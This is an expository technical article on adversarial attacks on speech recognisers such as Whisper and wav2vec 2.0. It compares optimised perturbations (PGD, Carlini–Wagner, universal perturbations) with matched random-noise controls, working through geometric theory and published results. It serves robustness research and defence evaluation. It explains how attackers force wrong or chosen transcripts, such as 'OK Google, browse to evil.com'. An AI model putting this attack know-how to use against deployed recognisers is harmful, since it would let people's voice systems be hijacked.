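# Perturbation size versus adversarial optimisation in speech recognition failures

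## What is being asked, and how size and damage are measured

A speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded speech into text. Current systems are neural networks, and they make mistakes when other sound is mixed into the recording. That sound may be ordinary noise, such as traffic or a second voice, or a signal that someone computed from the network's parameters to make the transcript wrong.

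Early computed attacks synthesised new sounds that machines recognised as commands, or shifted a transcript towards a similar-sounding phrase. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, started from existing recordings and made DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser of the time, output whole sentences they had chosen. They tried ten wrong sentences on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. The peak of the added sound was on average 31 decibels below the peak of the speech, a gap they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

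An attack on a speech recogniser adds sound and uses computation to choose which sound to add. The error rate under attack cannot show by itself whether that choice causes the harm, because any sound defeats a recogniser if it is loud enough. This could be true even of a sound described as "faint", since the word refers to how people hear it.

Let x be the recording and δ the added signal, or perturbation, so that the system receives x + δ. The question needs a counterfactual in which δ is replaced with unoptimised noise of the same size. Size accounts for the damage that remains, and optimisation accounts for the rest. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong on clean speech, 45% under attack, and 8% under noise as large as the attack. The attack raises the error rate by 40 percentage points, of which 3 are due to size and 37 to optimisation.

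Researchers can run this swap as an experiment. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, draw each noise sample at random from the range allowed for the attack, clip the result as they clip the attack, and leave out the optimisation. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) uses a similar baseline, Gaussian noise rescaled for each recording to match the attack's level. This kind of noise is called a matched noise control.

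The subtraction is harder to interpret than it looks. Whether two perturbations are the same size depends on how size is measured, and hiss does not do the same harm as a competing voice at the same level. A point of error rate also has no fixed meaning once a transcript is mostly wrong.

### From waveform to text

Digital speech is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. The recogniser has to turn that list into a few dozen letters, but the list doesn't mark which stretch of sound belongs to which letter. Two recogniser designs recur in the experiments on attacks.

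The first is wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which takes raw audio samples as input. Convolutional layers slide small filters along the signal and produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds. A Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, then adds context from the whole utterance. A final linear layer scores the possible characters at each time step.

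That leaves about 49 guesses per second, far more than the number of letters spoken in that time. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method used to train the model, handles the surplus by adding a "blank" to the alphabet. Merging consecutive repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks gives the text. With an underscore for the blank, "h e l l _ l o" becomes "hello", while "h e l l l o" becomes "helo". Many frame-by-frame sequences reduce to the same text, so the probability of a text is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of each sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, one per frame. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the sum. Training lowers this loss for the correct transcript, and an attacker can perturb the audio to raise it.

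Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, is an encoder-decoder model. It first converts the sound into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). An encoder summarises the table. A decoder then produces the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each from the audio and the tokens already produced. Radford and colleagues call this decoder an "audio-conditional language model". The decoder continues until it produces an end token (*Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, 2025).

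This difference affects how each design fails. In a CTC model, as Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, the prediction at each time step is independent of the other predictions, given the audio. The Transformer underneath still carries information along the utterance, so a disturbance in one place can alter frames elsewhere, but a wrong letter does not itself feed into the next one. In Whisper, a wrong token becomes part of the input for all later tokens. A CTC model can also output at most one character per frame, whereas the length of Whisper's output is not closely tied to the length of the speech.

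Both designs are still in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems and found that those with Transformer decoders had the best average accuracy, while CTC models were among the faster ones. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) includes models of both designs, built on the same kind of wav2vec 2.0 encoder.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of damage is the word error rate (WER). One aligns the output with a reference transcript and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the reference,

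WER = 100 · (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose the speaker said "turn the lights off" and the system returned "turn the light off now". That is one substitution and one insertion against four reference words, so the WER is 50%. The character error rate counts errors in characters instead of words. The output lacks one "s" and has four extra characters, including the space, against a reference of 19, which gives 26%. Character error rate penalises near misses, such as "light" for "lights", less than WER does.

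Insertions have no upper bound, so WER can exceed 100%. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, report 115% for the smallest English-only Whisper model under one attack. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, since every word counts as deleted. Of two systems with similar scores near 100%, one may output nothing while the other outputs paragraphs nobody spoke.

Small differences in WER can be misleading when the rate is low, because WER counts harmless differences in punctuation and spelling as errors along with real mistakes. Radford and colleagues therefore standardise the text before scoring, which cut Whisper's WER by up to half on several datasets. If noise changes WER by only a few tenths of a point, the effect is hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters standardised the text.

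WER can also mislead readers who don't check which reference it uses. When an attacker wants a particular sentence, researchers often score the output against that sentence instead of the true one. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) do this in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, so a WER of zero there means the attack worked perfectly. They also report a success rate, the percentage of clips whose transcript matches the reference exactly.

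### Measuring the size of a perturbation

The simplest restriction on an attacker is a peak limit ε, also called an ℓ∞ limit, which no sample of δ may exceed in absolute value. Unless recordings are scaled to the same peak, the same ε is larger relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one. Prescott and colleagues first scale every recording so that its largest sample is 1, which means an ε of 0.001 is 60 decibels below the peak of the speech. Olivier and Raj convert their limits into average signal-to-noise ratios and get about 38 decibels for ε = 0.005 and 49 for ε = 0.0015.

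An energy limit, or ℓ2 limit, caps the whole perturbation instead of each sample. It uses the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared samples. Comparing that norm with the norm of the speech gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 20 · log10(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), in decibels (dB).

A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) rearrange the SNR formula to limit the size of the attacker's perturbation. For a target SNR of s decibels, ‖δ‖₂ may be at most ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20).

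For example, the four-sample speech signal x = (0.8, −0.4, 0.2, −0.4) has a norm of 1, because its squares add up to 1. The perturbation δ = (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) has a norm of 0.1, because its squares add up to 0.01. The speech is therefore 10 times the perturbation in amplitude and 100 times in energy, which is an SNR of 20 dB. Dividing δ by 10 raises the amplitude ratio to 100, the energy ratio to 10,000 and the SNR to 40 dB. Each further 20 dB multiplies the amplitude ratio by 10 and the energy ratio by 100.

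Two other common measures are relative peak loudness (dBx) and segmental SNR. Relative peak loudness compares the largest absolute sample of δ with the largest of x, in decibels. Carlini and Wagner subtract the speech level from the perturbation level, so their figures are negative. Pizzi and colleagues subtract the other way round and get positive figures, so a higher figure means a quieter perturbation in their paper but a louder one in Carlini and Wagner's. Segmental SNR is the average of the SNRs computed over short frames of the recording. A perturbation that drowns out the quiet passages scores poorly on it, even if the perturbation is modest overall.

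Which of two perturbations is bigger can depend on the measure. The table compares the δ above with a perturbation that has the same energy but spreads it unevenly.

| Measure | Even: (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | Uneven: (0.09, −0.03, 0.03, −0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SNR | 20 dB | 20 dB |
| dBx, Carlini and Wagner's sign | −24.1 dB | −19.0 dB |
| Segmental SNR, two samples per frame | 19.0 dB | 21.2 dB |

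Suppose an evenly spread perturbation and an uneven one have the same SNR. The uneven one is larger by peak but smaller by segmental SNR, because most of it falls where the speech is loud. The 31 dB that Carlini and Wagner report compares peaks, so their perturbation may not be as faint as one at 31 dB SNR in another paper.

The choice of size measure matters for the counterfactual because a control matched on one measure usually differs on another. Noise spread evenly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square amplitude of ε/√3, while a perturbation that sits at +ε or −ε in every sample has a root-mean-square amplitude of ε. Both obey the same peak limit, but the noise has 4.8 dB less energy.

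Energy matching can also mislead when the stated SNR sets the exact energy of some perturbations but only limits the energy of others. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues rescale babble and competing speech to the exact target SNR, and scale the attack to use its whole budget. However, they start their Gaussian noise at a fixed amplitude of 0.01 and reduce it only if it exceeds the budget. In a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, this noise gives an SNR of about 20 dB even when the condition is labelled 0 dB. A comparison at that label would be between weak noise and a very strong attack.

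Current papers mostly state perturbation budgets as SNR. The attacks compared in *TransferBreaker* (2026) use 27 dB per recording, and *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses 30 dB. *TransferBreaker* treats SNR as directly controlling how noticeable the noise is, while the other paper warns that SNR over a whole recording guarantees nothing about perception. The second view is sounder, because one SNR value can hide a lot even in four samples. Perceptual quality scores are meant to measure what SNR misses.

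### What an attacker optimises

Most of the attacks in this literature are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a small change in each audio sample would change the loss. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system outputs any wrong transcript, including gibberish, while a targeted attack must make it output one chosen sentence, such as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", which Olivier and Raj used.

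Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for untargeted attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, working on image classifiers, framed an attack as a search for the highest loss inside a set of allowed perturbations. For speech that becomes

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the recogniser, y the correct transcript and L the loss. The norm may be the peak or the Euclidean one. The loss stands in for WER, which moves in whole words and offers no gradient to follow. Prescott and colleagues raise the CTC loss for wav2vec 2.0 and, for Whisper, the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model finds each correct token. The objective need not involve the transcript at all: Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also ran a version that pushes the network's internal representation as far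 as possible from its value on clean speech. "Optimised" always means optimised for something, and a perturbation computed for one objective may do less harm by another measure.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, the standard targeted method, has a different objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBx(δ) ≤ τ.

Here t is the chosen sentence, ℓ is a loss that falls as the output approaches t, and c sets the balance between reaching t and keeping the perturbation quiet. After each success, the attacker lowers τ, the ceiling on the perturbation's size, and tries again. PGD therefore gives the damage done at a fixed perturbation size, while Carlini–Wagner gives the size at which the attack achieves a fixed outcome.

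The noise control is much more useful for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones. Loud random noise readily causes wrong words, but practically no volume of it will make a recogniser output a web address that the attacker chose beforehand. A successful targeted attack is therefore already strong evidence of optimisation, and running the control beside it adds little. An untargeted error could result from the perturbation's size alone, so the control is needed to test whether optimisation contributed.

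A universal perturbation falls between noise and an ordinary attack because it exploits the model without being fitted to a particular utterance. The attacker computes a single δ to raise the average loss over many recordings, then adds it to other recordings. *Hearing the Unspoken* includes a three-second universal perturbation as a baseline, optimised over the training part of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings.

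### Why the answer matters

If the size of a perturbation does the harm, engineers can already filter the input or train on noisy speech, and test a system with noise at rising levels. Optimised structure is harder to deal with. Pizzi and colleagues trained four recognisers with added noise, reverberation and speed changes. The training made some of them harder to attack but left the wav2vec model almost exactly as vulnerable as before. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), citing earlier studies, also cautions that robustness under natural conditions does not automatically carry over to attacks.

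Some defences do disrupt the structure, but they also increase errors on clean speech. Olivier and Raj used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input before transcription, on one Whisper model. This lowered the WER under a PGD attack at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, which would affect every user even without an attack.

The difference between random noise and optimised attacks also matters for testing. Prescott and colleagues passed attacked audio through neural codecs, which are networks that compress sound, and found that intermediate levels of compression removed much of the damage. Most of that benefit disappeared when they used an adaptive attack, which is optimised through the codec as well as the recogniser. Random noise at the same limits barely changed the error rate at any compression level, so testing with noise alone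 would have missed the weakness.

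## Theory: why direction can matter more than size

Random noise can miss a weakness that an attack exploits, even in a model far simpler than a speech recogniser. Suppose a program only has to choose between "light" and "lights". It multiplies each of the d audio samples by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant b, and outputs "lights" if the resulting score, w·x + b, is positive. Here x is the list of samples and w is the list of weights. Recordings that score exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two outputs. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but very close to any recording, a smooth network behaves almost like this program, with the gradient of its score in place of w.

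### The best direction and a random one

In a linear model with weights w, adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If δ has norm r, this change equals r‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between δ and w. It is largest, at r‖w‖, when δ points in the same direction as w. Each sample's change then has the same sign as its weight, so the small effects on the score add up.

In random noise of the same norm, most of these effects cancel. The squared components of δ along d perpendicular directions, one of which is the direction of w, add up to r². If the noise has no preferred direction, each squared component averages r²/d, so the typical component along w is r/√d. The score therefore moves by about r‖w‖/√d, and half the time it moves away from the boundary.

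best shift / typical random shift = r‖w‖ / (r‖w‖/√d) = √d

Five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second has d = 80,000 samples, so √d ≈ 283, or about 49 dB. Random noise would have to be about 49 dB louder than the attack to move the score as far.

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved the √d factor for linear classifiers. They wanted to explain why image networks that withstood random noise failed under tiny computed changes. Their toy example shows how a boundary can be so close to the data. Each image contains one vertical or horizontal line, and every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical images and darker in the horizontal ones. A classifier that sums the pixels separates the two kinds perfectly. An attacker can defeat it by shifting every pixel by that slight amount, while random shifts of the same size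 nearly cancel in the sum.

If the perturbation instead has a peak limit ε, the attacker sets each sample of δ to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. This moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Uniform noise under the same limit has a root-mean-square amplitude of ε/√3, so it typically moves the score by ε‖w‖₂/√3.

best shift / typical noise shift = √3 · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

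This ratio depends on how the weights are spread. If all 80,000 have the same magnitude, it is 490, or 54 dB. If only 800 of them matter (a twentieth of a second of sound), it falls to 49, or 34 dB, because the peak limit stops the attacker from concentrating energy on those samples. An energy limit allows that concentration, so the ratio is then √d whatever the weights. About 5 dB of each peak-limited figure comes from the attack's extra energy rather than its direction.

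### Why many random draws barely help

A tester could draw noise a million times and keep the worst result. With 80,000 audio samples, the shift from one draw follows a bell curve almost exactly, with a standard deviation of r‖w‖/√d. The largest of a million such shifts is about 5 standard deviations, while the optimum is 283 standard deviations. The million draws therefore close 14 dB of the 49 dB gap and leave 35 dB. A trillion draws would reach only about 7 standard deviations.

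Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a bound on the chance of success. Let a be the distance from the input to a flat boundary, which is also the norm of the smallest successful attack. If a tester draws noise uniformly from a ball of radius ρ around the input, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

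½ · (1 − a²/ρ²)^(d/2).

For d = 80,000 the bound works out as follows.

| Noise radius compared with the smallest attack | Chance that one draw changes the output, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 times (6 dB) | 10^−4998 |
| 10 times (20 dB) | 10^−175 |
| 32 times (30 dB) | 2 × 10^−18 |
| 100 times (40 dB) | 0.9% |
| 283 times (49 dB) | 30% |

Noise causes almost no errors until it is roughly 40 dB louder than the attack, and then errors become common quite quickly. The gap measured on real speech recognisers is also about 40 dB.

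Real image networks are less extreme than this. Sutton and colleagues first found a small successful attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations with norms up to ten times as large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on about 41% of the images that the attack had fooled. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, that share would be at most about one image in 5,000. Either the boundary bends towards the images, or the attack overestimated the distance because it searched along a single direction. On the larger ImageNet photographs, with about 150,000 numbers each, the figures were 1.4% and 2.5% for two networks. Those rates are still higher than would be expected with a flat boundary, but random noise failed on nearly every photograph even at ten times the size of the attack.

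Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which the difference between noise and attack disappears. If typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, random noise keeps a constant chance of pushing them across it. Such a model would fail in ordinary use, so the paradox arises only for a classifier with some margin. They warn that a fixed limit on the noise's peak lets its energy grow with the number of samples, which weakens the protection that high dimension gives.

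### Noise that is only partly random

An attacker can also optimise a perturbation within a limited set of directions, which is a case between pure noise and a full attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call this semi-random noise. They draw m random directions and look for the smallest combination of them that changes the output. With m = 1 this is random noise along a single line, and with m = d, the dimension of the input, it is an unrestricted attack.

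For flat boundaries and L possible outputs, they prove that

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ ‖semi-random perturbation‖ / ‖smallest attack‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m)

with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)η. Here η is a small number that one may choose, and the factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on η and m but not on d. With η = 0.05 both factors lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. At m = 1 the range is much wider, since a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

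Optimising over even a few directions therefore greatly reduces the perturbation size needed. In 80,000 dimensions, random noise has to be about 49 dB louder than the full attack to have the same effect. An attacker who controls ten random directions needs a perturbation only 39 dB louder than the full attack, and one who controls 800 needs it 20 dB louder. Choosing the most damaging of a million random draws is about as effective as optimising over 24 random directions.

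The result extends to curved boundaries if they bend slowly enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls that touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the ball at the tightest spot. The theorem requires

κ · ‖smallest attack‖ ≤ 0.2 · m / (ζ₂ · d)

for every boundary near the input, and then the √(d/m) law holds with slightly looser constants (0.875 below and 1.45 above). The dimension appears in this condition because random noise has to travel so much further than the attack, nearly all of it sideways, and a slight bend matters over that distance. For pure noise in 80,000 dimensions, the balls must have a radius at least 400,000 times the distance to the boundary.

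In tests on four image networks, the average size of the semi-random perturbation came within 10% of the prediction, but the smallest subspace reported had m = d/100. The researchers found the curvature κ too hard to estimate, so they inspected two-dimensional slices through the boundary, which met the curvature condition at m = d/1,000. To meet it for pure noise on a five-second recording, the boundary would need to be 80 times flatter. The evidence for the law is strong for partly random perturbations, but the figure of 49 dB for pure noise is an extrapolation. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that it can be too high.

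### Attacks as a consequence of errors in noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the mistakes image classifiers make under strong random noise already imply errors very close to the clean image. If so, small adversarial attacks need no special explanation.

Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every sample and a flat boundary at distance a. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that component also has standard deviation σ. The noise causes an error when the component exceeds a, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−a/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

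a = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The noise has a norm of about σ√d, or 283σ for a five-second recording. The nearest error is therefore about 120 times closer than a typical noisy copy, a difference of 42 dB. In three dimensions, typical noise has a norm of 1.73σ, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Level below the noise, d = 80,000 |
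|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 47 dB |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 42 dB |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 39 dB |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 35 dB |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. A model would have to be almost perfect in loud noise to make quiet attacks impossible, which is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images still misclassified 22.5% of test images with the same kind of noise.

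To test the formula, they found the noise level at which each image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to find the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that a flat boundary predicts. A network trained on attacks deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The formula is not exact for individual images. One panda photograph was misclassified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time under noise. At that noise level, the formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, but a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance the formula gives for the poodle.

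Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any model. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound is exact for a flat boundary, and errors are at least as close for any other shape. But the theorem applies to the noisy copies and does not guarantee an error near the clean input, so the claim about ordinary attacks still assumes that the boundary is roughly flat.

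A classifier of handwritten digits shows that this assumption can fail. Adversarial training made the classifier resistant to small perturbations but did not improve its performance in noise, and the paper attributes this to a boundary that is far from flat.

Other theorems derive the existence of nearby errors from the distribution of the inputs instead of from added noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the argument for inputs spread over a high-dimensional sphere. If errors occupy a non-trivial share of the sphere, most points on it are a short distance from an error. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds that the smallest attack on very wide networks with random weights has a norm of about 1/√d times that of the input, where d is the input dimension. For five seconds of audio, that would mean an SNR near 49 dB, up to an unknown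 constant. Speech is not spread evenly over a sphere and nobody uses a recogniser with random weights, so these results show only that nearby errors can occur without an unusual flaw.

### The same geometry as a guarantee

Randomised smoothing turns tolerance of noise into protection against attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed version g, which returns whatever output f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is present. Let p_A be the probability of the most common output and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with a norm below

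R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output of g. With only two outputs this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A = 1 − μ, it is the same distance as in the formula for the nearest error.

The proof explains the match. An attack shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, the shift most reduces the majority class's share of the copies when the boundary is flat, perpendicular to δ, and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original centre. The majority changes once the centre reaches that boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case for g, although it is the best case in the isoperimetric inequality. Smoothing can help because scattered errors can lie close to every noisy copy without making up a majority of the copies.

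With p_A = 99% and d = 80,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 42 dB quieter than the noise that must be added. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies of one input, even if f gives the same answer on all of them.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to five-second, 80,000-sample recordings of environmental sounds. With σ = 0.0025, the added noise had an SNR of 52 dB, and the median certificate covered perturbations at 91 dB. Raising σ to 0.02 extended the median certificate to larger perturbations, at 73 dB, but lowered certified accuracy from 68.7% to 65.5%. The median radius was 3.2σ in both cases, the most that their 10,000 noisy copies could certify. Attacks on speech recognisers typically use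 SNRs between about 27 and 49 dB. Covering an attack at 35 dB with the same radius of 3.2σ would require noise about 4 dB louder than the recording. The improvement that Olivier and Raj saw on Whisper at 35 dB was measured against one attack and is not certified in this way.

### What speech adds

White noise spreads its energy over every direction, including frequencies to which the recogniser barely responds. Noise with a spectrum like speech puts less of its energy into those frequencies, so its effective d is below 80,000 and the attack has a smaller advantage over it. The √d law is therefore less accurate for a competing voice than for white noise.

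Whisper's logarithmic spectrogram adds another complication, because a faint sound can change a quiet band a lot and a loud band hardly at all. This bends the boundary but does not alter d, because noise and attack both act on the waveform. Park and colleagues show that adding the smoothing noise to the spectral features certifies robustness to changes in those features, and that no simple conversion turns this into a limit on changes to the waveform.

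Carlini and Wagner tested the linear account on DeepSpeech. They took one step in the direction of the sign of the gradient, which would be the optimal perturbation under a peak limit if the model were linear. This caused wrong transcripts but did not produce chosen sentences. Moving in this direction at first reduced the loss faster than moving in the direction of a successful attack, but the improvement soon stopped. They attribute this to the spectral front end and the many repeated steps of the recurrent network. The linear account therefore fits untargeted attacks near the recording much better than targeted ones.

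A transcript also involves many decisions instead of one. Suppose a five-second recording contains ten words and each depends on its own half second of sound. To change every word, the attacker has to divide the energy among ten segments, which reduces the shift in each score by a factor of √10. Noise already covers the whole recording, so its effect on each score stays the same. The attacker's advantage over noise therefore falls from √80,000 to √8,000, or from 49 to 39 dB. That is close to the measured gap of about 40 dB, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since real words share context and a decoder like Whisper's can turn one wrong token into several. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target needed about 0.1 dB more distortion, and that forcing the maximum of 50 characters per second raised the average level from −31 to −18 dB.

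The theorem for semi-random noise weakens too, because L becomes the number of possible transcripts, which is extremely large. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) avoids this problem for certificates by reducing the output to a yes-or-no test of whether the transcript stays within a set distance of a reference sentence. If noisy copies pass with probability p, the usual formula gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) within which most of them still pass. This guarantees that the output is stable, but not that the transcript is correct.

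### Whether the two views conflict

Both accounts describe the same boundary. Fawzi and colleagues calculate how loud noise must be to cross it from a given distance, while Ford and colleagues use the error rate in noise to calculate how close it must be. In 80,000 dimensions, the first calculation gives 49 dB and the second 42 dB. They differ only because noise that typically moves the score as far as the attack does causes errors 16% of the time, whereas the second calculation uses an error rate of 1%.

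In both accounts, the harm done by a perturbation of a given size depends almost entirely on its direction. The noise in Ford and colleagues' formula is over 100 times larger than the attack, so their argument gives no reason to expect damage from noise as quiet as the attack. They argue that optimisation finds the nearest part of a region of errors that much louder noise would sometimes reach, rather than exploiting a separate kind of flaw.

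There is more disagreement about whether training on noise helps. Ford and colleagues report that it moderately improved resistance to attacks, whereas Sutton and colleagues saw no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. The geometry suggests that any improvement should be modest, because the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. If different recognisers have roughly flat boundaries, one that withstands twice as much noise as another should also need an attack twice as large, though the digit classifier suggests this may not hold.

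## Random noise held to the same peak limit

If a perturbation's direction matters as much as the geometry suggests, random noise held to an attack's peak limit should barely change the error rate. An experimenter can test this with a noise control drawn uniformly from −ε to +ε and clipped in the same way as the attack.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020), which presents an attack on networks that identify who is speaking, acknowledges that the high error rates it reports prove little without a comparison to random noise held to the same peak limit.

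### Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Prescott and colleagues ran the control on 1,000 recordings from the clean test set of LibriSpeech, sampled about evenly across speakers. They tested undefended base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 at five peak limits. Their PGD attack took 100 steps of size ε/40 without restarts, so it could move a sample by 2.5ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. The attack started from uniform noise drawn in the same way as the control, so the noise condition is in effect the attack before its first step.

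They also scored the audio against the clean recording with two automatic measures. PESQ estimates the sound quality a listener would report, and reaches 4.64 when the audio is unchanged. STOI estimates how intelligible the speech remains, with a maximum of 1.

| Peak limit ε | Added sound | Whisper WER | Whisper PESQ / STOI | wav2vec 2.0 WER | wav2vec 2.0 PESQ / STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5.25% | 4.64 / 1.00 | 3.94% | 4.64 / 1.00 |
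| 0.0001 | Noise | 5.28% | 4.64 / 1.00 | 3.89% | 4.64 / 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | PGD | 6.75% | 4.63 / 1.00 | 5.77% | 4.63 / 1.00 |
| 0.001 | Noise | 5.21% | 4.30 / 0.999 | 3.89% | 4.30 / 0.999 |
| 0.001 | PGD | 38.46% | 4.12 / 0.997 | 10.06% | 4.24 / 0.998 |
| 0.005 | Noise | 5.51% | 2.97 / 0.993 | 4.02% | 2.97 / 0.993 |
| 0.005 | PGD | 76.78% | 2.85 / 0.982 | 17.38% | 2.90 / 0.988 |
| 0.01 | Noise | 5.60% | 2.23 / 0.983 | 4.43% | 2.23 / 0.983 |
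| 0.01 | PGD | 82.09% | 2.16 / 0.965 | 23.23% | 2.19 / 0.975 |
| 0.02 | Noise | 6.14% | 1.63 / 0.962 | 5.23% | 1.63 / 0.962 |
| 0.02 | PGD | 95.52% | 1.59 / 0.932 | 34.12% | 1.60 / 0.947 |

At ε = 0.005, the attack adds 71.5 percentage points to Whisper's error rate, and noise adds 0.26. For wav2vec 2.0, the figures are 13.4 and 0.08. Noise therefore accounts for less than 1% of the increase in both models at this ε. Its share is largest for wav2vec 2.0 at ε = 0.02, where the attack adds 30.2 points and noise adds 1.3.

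Even these small shares may be too high. At ε = 0.001 both models made slightly fewer errors with noise than without, so differences of a few hundredths of a point are not meaningful. The uncertainty in the attack's effect is larger, but even the lower end of Whisper's 95% confidence interval at ε = 0.001 (38.46% ± 5.15 points) is about 28 points above the noise result.

The attacker gets 100 attempts to improve the perturbation, whereas the noise gets one random draw. A fairer comparison might keep the worst of 100 draws. In the linear model, that draw moves a score about 2.5 times as far as a typical one. Noise at ε = 0.02 is four times as large as noise at 0.005, so about a quarter of single draws at 0.02 should move a score at least that far in the harmful direction. Single draws at 0.02 add only 0.89 points to Whisper's WER, so the worst of 100 draws at 0.005 should add at most about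 four times that, or roughly 3.5 points, compared with 71.5 for the attack.

The attack results are better read as a minimum estimate of the errors optimisation can cause, because Prescott and colleagues did not restart PGD from several random points and the loss it maximises is only a proxy for WER. For Whisper, the loss scores each token as if the decoder had produced all the earlier ones correctly, which stops being true after the first mistake. A stronger attack might widen the gap between optimised perturbations and random noise.

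### Whether extra energy explains the gap

Prescott and colleagues attribute the damage to the structure of the perturbation, because noise and PGD have comparable PESQ and STOI scores at each limit. But PGD's scores are consistently a little lower once ε reaches 0.001. At ε = 0.02, STOI is 0.962 for noise and 0.932 for the PGD attack on Whisper. The attack may therefore do more damage simply because it distorts the audio more.

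A difference in energy could produce such a pattern. PGD repeatedly moves samples in the direction of the gradient's sign, and many may end up at the peak limit. If all of them do, the attack's root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude is ε, compared with ε/√3 for the control noise. The attack then has three times the energy of the noise, which is the full 4.8 dB difference.

The same thing would happen in *TransferBreaker*, which converts its minimum SNR of 27 dB into a peak limit by setting ε to the RMS amplitude of the speech divided by 10^(27/20). A perturbation at this limit in every sample has an SNR of 27 dB, but uniform noise under the same limit has an SNR of 31.8 dB.

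The 4.8 dB is a maximum. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Never Stop Speaking* that the magnitudes of finished PGD perturbations can fall in different ranges for different models. A sample where the gradient's sign keeps changing moves back and forth instead of settling at the limit.

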